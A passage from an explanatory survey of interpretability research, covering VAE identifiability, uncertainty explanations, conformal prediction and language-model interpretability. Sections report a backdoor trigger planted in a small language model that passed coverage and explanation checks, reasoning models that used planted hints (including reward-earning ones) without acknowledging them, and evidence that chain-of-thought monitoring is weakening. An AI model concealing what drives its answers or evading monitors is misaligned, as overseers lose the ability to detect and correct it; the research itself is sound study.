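Both u₁ and u₂ have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½ × (Var(z₂) − Var(z₁)) = 0, and Gaussian variables produced in this way are independent if their covariance is zero. So u₁ and u₂ are independent standard Gaussians, with the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂. The joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on the distance from the origin, and rotating the axes doesn't change that distance.

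The decoder has to change to match. Solving for the old numbers gives

z₁ = (u₁ − u₂) / √2
z₂ = (u₁ + u₂) / √2

The new decoder calculates z₁ and z₂ from u₁ and u₂, then runs the old decoder on them. It produces the same images with the same probabilities. But increasing u₁ by 1 now raises both z₁ and z₂ by about 0.71, so the shape grows and rotates at once. Any other angle would work too, so infinitely many models fit the images equally well, and in almost all of them each variable changes both the shape's size and its rotation.

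This is a failure of identifiability, because the distribution of the observed data doesn't uniquely determine the model's hidden parts. The chest clinic example had the same problem, since observational data couldn't distinguish the model from one with the arrow between smoking and lung cancer reversed. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

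If the decoder is linear, choosing a distribution other than the Gaussian makes it possible to recover independent latent variables, apart from their order and scale. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are spread evenly over a square, turning the axes produces a diamond, so the distribution changes. Neural network decoders are not linear, and Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem returns with arbitrary decoders.

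They prove that for any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. To construct these transformations, they stretch or squeeze each variable separately until it is a standard Gaussian, rotate the result as above, and then reverse the first step. In the example of the square, this rearranges the points inside but leaves them evenly spread.

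A method that learns only from images therefore can't be guaranteed to find the right hidden variables, though it might in practice if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the images.

### The experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues tested this on a large scale. They trained six kinds of VAE on seven sets of images, with six settings for the strength of the term meant to encourage disentanglement. They repeated each combination with 50 random seeds (which determine the random numbers used in training), for a total of 12,600 models. They knew the true factors behind every image, so they could score how well each model had separated them.

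On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and setting together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, and a poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one.

Researchers can't get around this by using disentanglement scores to pick the best of many trained models, because all six scores require knowledge of the true factors, which is what people hope to discover. Locatello and colleagues found that measures available without labels, such as how accurately a model reconstructs images, were not a reliable guide to the best model. They also tried choosing the settings on one set of images and using them on another. When they used the same score on both sets, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model 59% of the time. When they changed the score as well, this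 fell to 55%.

A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), notes that the scores don't always pick out the same models as disentangled. Models with higher scores also didn't reliably need fewer examples to learn a new task.

The images were simple and mostly artificial, and other methods or settings might have done better. Still, the experiment undermines the common practice of supporting a method with a single VAE in which one hidden variable neatly controls size. That example shows that such a model exists, but not that the method would find it again with another random seed.

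### When latent variables can be recovered

Additional assumptions or data can rule out the unwanted rotations. Doing this is a central aim of causal representation learning, which tries to recover both the latent variables and the causal relationships among them. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, review when this is possible.

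Labels can help even if they don't name the latent variables. Suppose each image comes with a group label, and in group B the variance of z₁ is 4 instead of 1. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ in that group is ½ × (1 − 4) = −1.5, so they are no longer independent. Requiring the latent variables to be independent within every group therefore rules out the 45-degree rotation. Moran and Aragam describe theorems that extend this idea to non-linear decoders, where the label can be the time of an observation or another extra variable. Under suitable conditions, the latent variables can be recovered except for their order and a one-to-one change of scale in each.

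The labels are sometimes unnecessary. If the latent variables form several distinct Gaussian clusters, the positions of the clusters can rule out rotations, provided that the decoder is piecewise linear and never gives two values of z the same output.

Interventions also provide information about causes. In Perturb-Seq experiments, biologists switch particular genes on or off and measure the activity of many genes in each cell. The latent variables might be biological processes, each affecting many genes. Moran and Aragam report a proof by Squires and colleagues that, even with a linear decoder, working out which latent variables cause which requires at least one intervention on every latent variable. The whole causal graph can be recovered if each intervention completely cuts one latent variable off from its causes and the causal relationships are linear. Buchholz and colleagues extended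 this result to non-linear decoders, for Gaussian latent variables.

Sparsity limits which observed features each latent variable can affect. An anchor feature, such as a gene that responds to a single biological process, depends on only one latent variable. In a topic model, the equivalent is a word that occurs in only one topic.

For example, suppose one article is 70% film and 30% technology, and another is the reverse. We could replace the two topics with two blends, one 80% film and 20% technology, the other 20% film and 80% technology. If the first article is now five-sixths the mostly-film blend and one-sixth the other, its share of film is still 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.70. Every word keeps its probability, so a model like pLSI, which assumes nothing about the proportions, fits the text equally well with the blends or the original topics. But if "movie" occurs only in the film topic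 and "software" only in the technology topic, both words occur in both blends. Neither blend then has an anchor word, so a model that requires one for each topic excludes them.

All these results depend on assumptions that are hard to check. A biologist can verify which gene an experiment switched on, but not that the experiment affected only one latent process. Nobody observes these processes, and researchers may not know how many there are. Moran and Aragam also say that researchers know little about how accurate the recovered variables are with limited data, or what happens when the assumptions are wrong.

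### Readable or identifiable

If most participants find the intruder in a topic, readers like them can recognise a theme in its top words. This doesn't guarantee that another equally good model would contain the same topic, or that the theme describes the documents well.

If a model is identifiable, any two versions of it that produce the same data distribution have the same latent variables, apart from stated ambiguities such as order and scale. This guarantee holds only if the assumptions are true, and estimates from a finite amount of data can still be inaccurate. Identifiability also doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the variables.

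The VAE with separate hidden variables for size and rotation is readable but not identifiable, since a version that mixes them by rotating the axes of the hidden space fits the images just as well. Principal component analysis, by contrast, finds the directions in which data vary most, and Moran and Aragam note that these components are well defined but often have no clear interpretation. For example, two analysts with the same data may get the same mixture of age, income and blood pressure, and neither may know what it represents.

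Even a readable and identifiable variable can get the wrong name. In Moran and Aragam's example, "size" could mean physical size, file size or the size of a population. A variable may also reflect something of no interest, such as which samples a laboratory processed in the same batch. To connect a latent variable to a concept, researchers need outside information, such as labels for that concept. The same problem arises for the internal features of language models, which a later section covers.

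A hidden variable's name matters most when somebody acts on it. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an employer whose model accurately predicts how long people stay in a job. The employer treats a short predicted stay as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence. But people also leave because of working conditions or better offers, so accurate predictions of who will leave are not evidence that the model measures diligence. Mukundan and colleagues would require the employer to justify the assumptions that rule out these other explanations, as part of a "validity case", which a later section describes.

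## Explaining why a model is uncertain

A classifier may give a handwritten digit a 50% chance of being a 7 because the writing is ambiguous, or because few sevens in its training data looked like this one. Ambiguous writing is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to noise or overlap in the data. An unfamiliar style leads to epistemic uncertainty, which is due to a lack of knowledge. More training examples should help with the unfamiliar style, but they won't make an ambiguous digit clearer.

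A single probability can't distinguish randomness in an outcome from lack of knowledge about it. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives the example of a coin. A forecast of 50% heads suits both a coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known.

### The entropy decomposition

A Bayesian neural network represents its uncertainty about its weights, the numbers it learns in training, with a posterior distribution instead of one fixed set of values. Computing this posterior exactly is infeasible, so practitioners either sample several sets of weights or train several networks separately as an ensemble, then compare the predictions.

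The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible answers. It is 0 bits if one answer is certain and 1 bit if two answers are equally likely. The decomposition is:

total = entropy of the average prediction
aleatoric = average entropy of the separate predictions
epistemic = total − aleatoric

The epistemic part is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, meaning how much uncertainty about the answer would disappear, on average, if someone learned the right weights. With two networks and two possible answers, 7 and 9:

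| Digit | Network 1: chance of a 7 | Network 2: chance of a 7 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Unfamiliar | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The average prediction is 50% in both rows, but only in the second do the networks disagree.

### Objections to the split

The epistemic part should be largest when nothing is known, but it isn't. If every probability from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, the epistemic part is only 0.28 bits, about half the figure for the two networks that disagreed. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this problem among several flaws that researchers found in the measure in 2023.

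Researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition can conflict with the measure. To adapt the paper's abstract example to medicine, suppose a hidden fact determines whether a drug works in children, while in adults it works half the time regardless. If all the training data come from adults, the measure puts the epistemic uncertainty about a child at 1 bit. Data from more adults would not reduce it, but the result for one child would remove it completely. "More data" could be taken to include data on children, but then whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data people can collect.

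*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that the epistemic and aleatoric parts of uncertainty can't vary independently when there are only a few networks. When two networks are each completely certain, the epistemic part can only be 0 bits, if they agree, or 1 bit, if they disagree. In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, the epistemic share of the total also fell as the networks grew, to about 20% for the largest.

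According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), some researchers respond to such problems by doubting that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is meaningful at all, while others blame particular mathematical versions of it. One alternative measures uncertainty with variance instead of entropy. For the unfamiliar digit, this gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.09 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.16.

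### CLUE: the nearest input that would make the model confident

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, explain uncertainty by finding a small, realistic change to the input that would make the classifier confident. Changing pixels directly tends to fail, because a little noise can lower the entropy without making the digit any clearer to a person. Their method, CLUE, therefore searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, the kind of image generator described in the previous section. It looks for latent numbers z that minimise

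L(z) = H(y | x(z)) + d(x(z), x₀)

Here x₀ is the original input, x(z) is the decoder's output for z, H is the classifier's uncertainty about x(z), and d is a weighted sum of the differences between x(z) and x₀. The search works as follows:

1. The encoder turns x₀ into a starting value of z.
2. The decoder turns z back into an input, and the classifier's uncertainty about it is measured.
3. The program adjusts z slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats step 2, for at most 35 rounds.
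4. The decoder produces the final input, and the program highlights how it differs from x₀.

In one example, a model predicting reoffending was uncertain about a woman over 45 with a felony charge and one prior conviction. It became confident if the charge was changed to a misdemeanour and the prior conviction removed, or if she was changed to a man aged 25 to 45. These changes describe the model and are no use to her as advice.

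Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on law students' grades, wine quality, credit card defaults, reoffending and handwritten digits, explaining roughly the 20% most uncertain cases in each. They compared it with two baselines, Local Sensitivity and U-FIDO. Local Sensitivity takes one step in the direction that reduces uncertainty fastest. U-FIDO selects some inputs and replaces them with values that are likely under a generative model. They ran the comparison on artificial data from another generative model so that they would know the true uncertainty. U-FIDO made smaller changes, but CLUE removed more uncertainty. On a score combining both measures, CLUE and U-FIDO each came first in four of ten comparisons.

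CLUE's advantage was clearer in a user study. Participants saw a case about which the model was uncertain, next to a similar one about which it was confident, and predicted whether the model would be confident about a third. The confident case came from CLUE, Local Sensitivity, another person or random selection. Ten machine learning graduate students took each of these four versions and answered 18 questions.

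| Source of the confident case | Correct overall | Correct when the model was confident | Correct when it was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% | 71% | 96% |
| Another person | 62% | 38% | 93% |
| Chance | 62% | 31% | 100% |
| Local Sensitivity | 53% | 21% | 93% |

Without CLUE, participants mostly answered "uncertain" whatever the third case was, so nearly all of CLUE's advantage came from cases where the model was confident. In a smaller study with digits, five students who saw CLUE's explanations got 88% right, compared with 67% for five who didn't. These results are good evidence that CLUE helps technically trained people predict a model's uncertainty. Neither study tested whether the explanations helped anyone make better decisions.

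### Several explanations, and scores for each input

As the reoffending example shows, there may be several ways to make a model confident. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) presents three extensions of CLUE. δ-CLUE starts the search from many random points within a distance δ of the original in latent space, but often finds near-duplicates. ∇-CLUE adds a reward for explanations that differ from one another. GLAM-CLUE learns a single shift in latent space for a whole group, such as one that turns uncertain 4s into confident 4s. After about 18 seconds of training, it explains a digit in 0.02 seconds, while CLUE takes 4.7. Ley and colleagues didn't test the extensions on people.

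Other methods score each input by its contribution to the uncertainty, which differs from its contribution to the prediction. A positive mammogram raises the probability of cancer from 1% to 9% and the entropy from 0.08 to 0.44 bits, so the diagnosis is more uncertain than before the test. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the entropy among the inputs.

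*Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for scoring how much each pixel contributes to an image classifier's uncertainty. The method first finds a similar image that the classifier confidently assigns to the same class. It then follows a path through an autoencoder's latent space from that image to the original, adding up each pixel's effect on the entropy along the way. The scores add up to approximately the whole entropy. Perez and colleagues also report that comparing an image with its CLUE counterpart gives poor pixel scores. They tested this by blurring the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how the entropy changed.

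*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) instead uses "uncertainty attribution" to mean how much an input's ordinary attribution varies across an ensemble. If a smudge makes every network uncertain to the same degree, the smudge's attribution may hardly vary, so it would get a low score by this measure and a high one by Perez and colleagues' method. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) scores each feature by how badly a second model reconstructs it.

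### Errors in the generative model, and changes in the population

CLUE's explanations depend on its autoencoder as well as on the classifier. When Antorán and colleagues used autoencoders that were too small, just encoding and decoding a digit the classifier was uncertain about made the classifier much more confident, because the autoencoder smoothed away the unusual details. The resulting explanations highlighted whatever the autoencoder couldn't reproduce, which wasn't necessarily what had made the classifier uncertain. Larger autoencoders reduced the problem. Perez and colleagues found that varying their autoencoder made a negligible difference, but their method also corrects for small reconstruction errors.

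An explanation of uncertainty can't help if the model is confident and wrong. Several discriminative networks trained on the mammogram screening population would all still give 9% after a positive test at the specialist clinic, where the right answer is 53%. Because they agree, the estimated epistemic uncertainty would be zero. Young proves that some kinds of training make the disagreement between networks shrink to zero even though the true epistemic uncertainty remains. In another setting, the disagreement reflects only the networks' random starting weights.

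### Uncertainty as a basis for counterfactuals

Sokol and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations in general should be based on uncertainty, including those meant to change a decision. A basic counterfactual method looks for the nearest input with a different outcome, which can produce absurd results. Antorán and colleagues give the example of telling someone that they would have got a loan if their age had been −10. Researchers have added many separate requirements to prevent this, often with improvised measures for each. Sokol and colleagues replace several of them:

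- A counterfactual is plausible if its epistemic uncertainty is low, since the model has then probably seen similar data.
- It is unambiguous if its aleatoric uncertainty is low, so that it isn't in a region where the classes overlap.
- It is robust if total uncertainty is low throughout its neighbourhood, so that retraining is less likely to reverse the outcome.

Keeping the counterfactual close to the original and changing few features still require a separate measure of distance. In tests on tabular data, the methods were highly competitive with established ones.

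The argument is attractive because it replaces ad hoc rules with two quantities that have a meaning outside explanation research. But the counterfactuals can only be as good as the uncertainty estimates, which Sokol and colleagues acknowledge depend on the type of model. A linear classifier becomes more confident the further an input is from its decision boundary, even where there are no data, so it might be very confident about an applicant aged −10. The objections to the entropy split also apply here.

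*AVCG* (Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin, 2026) addresses retraining more directly by searching for counterfactuals that work across a distribution of plausible models. It reports that these usually remain valid when the model changes.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about predictions without explaining them. It turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. In a common version, the user sets aside 99 labelled cases and scores each as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. Suppose the 90th-smallest score is 0.70. The set for a new case then includes every answer to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 30%. If the classifier gives a digit a 55% probability of being 7, 35% of being 9 and 10% of being 4, the set is {7, 9}.

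The guarantee holds for any classifier, although a poor one will produce large sets. It requires the new case to be exchangeable with the 99, which means that shuffling all 100 wouldn't change their joint distribution. It also holds only on average over cases, so the sets may be wrong much more often for some groups than for others. The set {7, 9} doesn't show which pen strokes made the digit look like a 7 or a 9.

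### Certifying predictions and certifying explanations

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) argue that no guarantee of this kind is enough to show that a model is trustworthy. They prove that two models can match on every measure computed from the test inputs, the right answers and the models' outputs, including accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage (how often the prediction sets contain the right answer). The models' explanations can still differ by almost any amount, and one model can be far less accurate than the other in use.

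The proof adds an input that is always zero in the test data. In the admissions example, this could be a secret code word worth 20 points. No applicant in the test data uses it, so the altered classifier makes the same predictions as the original. Once applicants learn the code word, the altered classifier admits all of them. An explanation based on the classifier's weights shows the difference immediately. In a simulation, switching on such an input cut accuracy from 82% to 41%.

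The theorem is correct but narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it covers only measures computed on the test data. Someone who ran the classifier on an application containing the code word would discover the problem without seeing any weights, although they would have to think of trying it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an explanation will reveal a hidden fault.

Shakhovska and colleagues then measured both kinds of failure under four kinds of stress. Their main classifier was a linear model that predicted which Telegram messages people would forward most. They required conformal coverage of at least 88%. They also measured how far the model's profile of feature weights had moved from a reference profile and set a limit of 0.20, where 0 means the two profiles have the same direction.

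| Stress | Change | Coverage | Movement of profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Testing on messages from May instead of January | Fell from 93% to 82% | Stayed at 0.18 |
| Scarcity | Training on 300 messages instead of 4,000 | Fell from 95% to 91% | Rose from 0.13 to 0.33 |
| Contamination | Planting a rare cue in up to 80% of the training messages in the "most forwarded" class | Stayed at about 90% | Rose from 0.10 to 0.18 |
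| Limited computing power | Deleting the smallest 70% of weights, with testing on messages from March | 88% | 0.26 |

Drift caused only the coverage check to fail, while scarce training data and deleted weights caused only the explanation check to fail, which supports using both. However, the explanation check measures how much the model has changed, not whether its explanation is faithful. The attributions for this linear model were exact throughout, so the explanation of a model trained on 300 messages was different but still faithful.

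Contamination is the most worrying case. With the most planted cues, adding the cue to other messages made the model misclassify 88% of them as heavily forwarded, compared with 28% when no cues were planted. Accuracy on held-out data that also contained the cue rose from 73% to 89%, so the model appeared to improve. The profile moved as the attack got stronger, but only to 0.18, so the poisoned model would have passed the explanation check too.

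Both checks also missed a fault planted in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A trigger phrase eventually changed the model's answer every time, while coverage on clean messages stayed at 88–90%. The explanations missed the trigger because they divided each prediction among the words in clean messages, which never contained it. In the admissions example, exact sufficient reasons would have exposed the code word even if no applicant had used it, because every reason for a rejection would have to include "no code word". But the exact methods described earlier already struggle with some networks of 30 features.

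## Language models: stated reasons and internal mechanisms

A language model is a probabilistic model of text. It takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write an answer, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

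P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates that list in a series of layers. In each layer, attention copies information between positions in the text, and then neurons process each position separately. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the list at that position. After the last layer, the model converts the updated list into a score sᵢ for each possible token i, and the token's probability is exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ). Anyone with the model's weights can follow this arithmetic, but there are billions of weights and, unlike the variables in the chest clinic, they have no names.

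### A token's probability and the truth of a claim

Suppose a model reads "The author of *Macbeth* is" and gives "William" 60% and "Shakespeare" 38%. These figures divide one answer between two wordings, so neither is the probability that Shakespeare wrote the play. In a fairy tale, "cheese" might get 90% after "the moon was made of", which is a good prediction about the text but is not evidence about the moon. Long sentences get low probabilities even when they are true, since 20 tokens at 90% each multiply to about 12%.

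A language model's probabilities are easier to use when the possible answers are fixed in advance. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose a label word for each class, took the model's probability for that word as the next token, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. If "positive" gets 30% and "negative" 10%, with the rest spread over other words, the rescaled probability of "positive" is 75%. They then deleted one word of the input at a time and scored each word by how far the probability fell.

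To test whether these scores were stable, they altered the texts with typos, deletions and rewordings, and counted how often the top-scoring word changed. It changed 47% of the time for two older text classifiers and 12.5% of the time for four language models. The language models were at least 50 times larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of design from that of size. A stable explanation may still be unfaithful, because a method can point to the same wrong word every time.

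Users can also ask a model how confident it is, but a reply such as "90%" is more generated text, and only testing can show whether such figures are calibrated. Models do have some information about their own accuracy. Richard Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the base model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy, and that the later training that made it an assistant worsened the match. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models asked to state their confidence mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, and were overconfident.

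Those models are now several generations old, and the figures don't apply to newer ones. Anyone who wants to rely on a current model's stated confidence has to test its calibration on the kind of question they plan to ask.

### Planted hints

Many models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning affects the answer because the model uses it as input when generating the answer. It may still be an incomplete explanation, because nothing in the procedure ensures that it includes everything else that affected the answer.

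In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to one of the options. Where the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. They used six kinds of hint:

- a statement that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer (sycophancy)
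- an apparent earlier answer by the model (consistency)
- a visual pattern marking the right options
- an answer in the question's metadata
- an answer in code that grades the response
- an answer presented as improperly obtained information

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers also trained a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards certain outputs, in settings where using the hint earned the reward. The model used the hints more but, Young reports, mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

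Young repeated the design on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or about 29% of those given with a hint. Models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. They acknowledged consistency hints least often (35.5%), followed by sycophancy hints (53.9%). A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

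Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A person who sees only the answer, as many users do, would therefore miss most of them.

These percentages are less exact than they look because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. One could count any mention of the professor who favoured option B, or only cases where the model admits to having followed the professor. In earlier work, Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On sycophancy hints, some of the methods agreed with each other hardly more than expected by chance.

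How often a model acknowledges an influence also depends heavily on the kind of influence. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

The test shows only whether the model left out one influence that the experimenters already knew about, so a rate of 25% doesn't mean that the other 75% of the reasoning was false. A model can leave out a hint while correctly describing why the hinted option is plausible. The model also needs no reasoning to use the hint, so there is little reason for the hint to appear in the text. When a problem is too hard to solve without writing out the steps, the written steps are more likely to be the ones the model uses.

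Models also omit influences on their answers when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on ordinary questions, such as yes-or-no questions comparing two places, asked in both orders. Some models applied different standards depending on the order but never mentioned it in their reasoning. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

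### Monitoring the reasoning

Incomplete reasoning may still reveal misbehaviour. If a model writes "I'll edit the test so that it passes", a reader can stop it, even if the rest of the text is unfaithful. A model's monitorability is the degree to which people or programs can detect such things. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the reasoning catches more misbehaviour than watching actions alone, and that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding that unfaithful reasoning was longer, because the two studies used different tasks and measured different things. A long text gives a monitor more evidence, even if it leaves out a particular hint.

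In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended monitoring models' written reasoning alongside other methods, but warned that this approach might be fragile. By late 2026 there was evidence that it was. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, November 2026) studied two abilities that would make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without writing out any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning shows.

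The first ability improved with some architectural changes and as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is exp(−average log p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so a model that gave every such token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. The second ability could increase with reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

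The link with perplexity is awkward for developers because the main aim of the first stage of training is to lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading laboratories to publish their figures. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute found that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

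Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The stage improved monitorability in all three models tested after other researchers' methods, such as compression or training against a monitor, which can make reasoning less readable. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. These results are encouraging, but the stage rewards reasoning that predicts the output, and reasoning can predict an answer very well without mentioning the hint that led to it.

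### Sparse features

The alternative is to examine the computation itself, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic (2023) explained that many researchers had given up on neurons, the natural starting point, because they often respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads the concepts across overlapping sets of neurons.

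A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It takes the activations a at some point in the network and describes them using a much larger number of features, most of which are zero for any given token:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here fᵢ ≥ 0 is the strength of feature i. The autoencoder learns the fixed direction dᵢ and the constant b. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus λ × (f₁ + … + f_M). The second term penalises active features, so a larger λ makes the description sparser but less accurate. A person or another language model then names each feature after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

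The names given to a sparse autoencoder's features may not fit them, as with the topics in a topic model, and a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the network uses those features. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, the usual summary scores were often similar to those for trained transformers.

### Tracing one answer

An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce a particular token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". The method works roughly as follows:

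1. Train a substitute for the model's neurons that does the same job using sparse features.
2. Run the prompt and record which features are active. Hold the attention pattern fixed, and add correction terms for whatever the features miss, so that the substitute gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later feature and to the output. With the attention pattern fixed, these contributions simply add up.
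4. Remove the features and connections that matter little, and group similar features under a label such as "Texas".
5. Change the grouped features in the original model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

In the graph for Dallas, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas". These combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" activity with activity for California, taken from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

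The last step is the strongest evidence. The first four describe a substitute for the model, which might reach the same answer in a different way, and people chose the labels. The last step intervened on the model itself, and it's hard to see why the model would have produced "Sacramento" if the "Texas" features had nothing to do with the state.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" compares a model's own account of how it added 36 and 59 with the mechanism it used. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a good explanation of how to add but not a faithful account of what the model did.

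Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts they thought they had found only a small part of the mechanism. The published cases come from that quarter, so they show what the method can do when it works, and an auditor should not expect similar results on any prompt they choose.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

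Researchers turned to sparse features because they believed that neurons were hopelessly mixed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this belief was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the original evidence for superposition, a circuit in an image classifier in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that nothing later in the network read that combination back out. Almost none of the neurons in the same classifier's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

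Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to mix concepts began with one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

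Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how far the audit goes into weak activations and how broadly it defines a single thing, and treats it as a rough guide. For example, a reader who didn't know how the "do it yourself" neuron had developed might well score it as a mixture.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used tests that depend less on such judgements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons, called "experts". Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations for each token raised the model's loss, the average of −log p, by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A language model given only the description could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy,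 since most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated things.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied by measuring 23 open models, keeping the same limit of 2.9% on the rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number:

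| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
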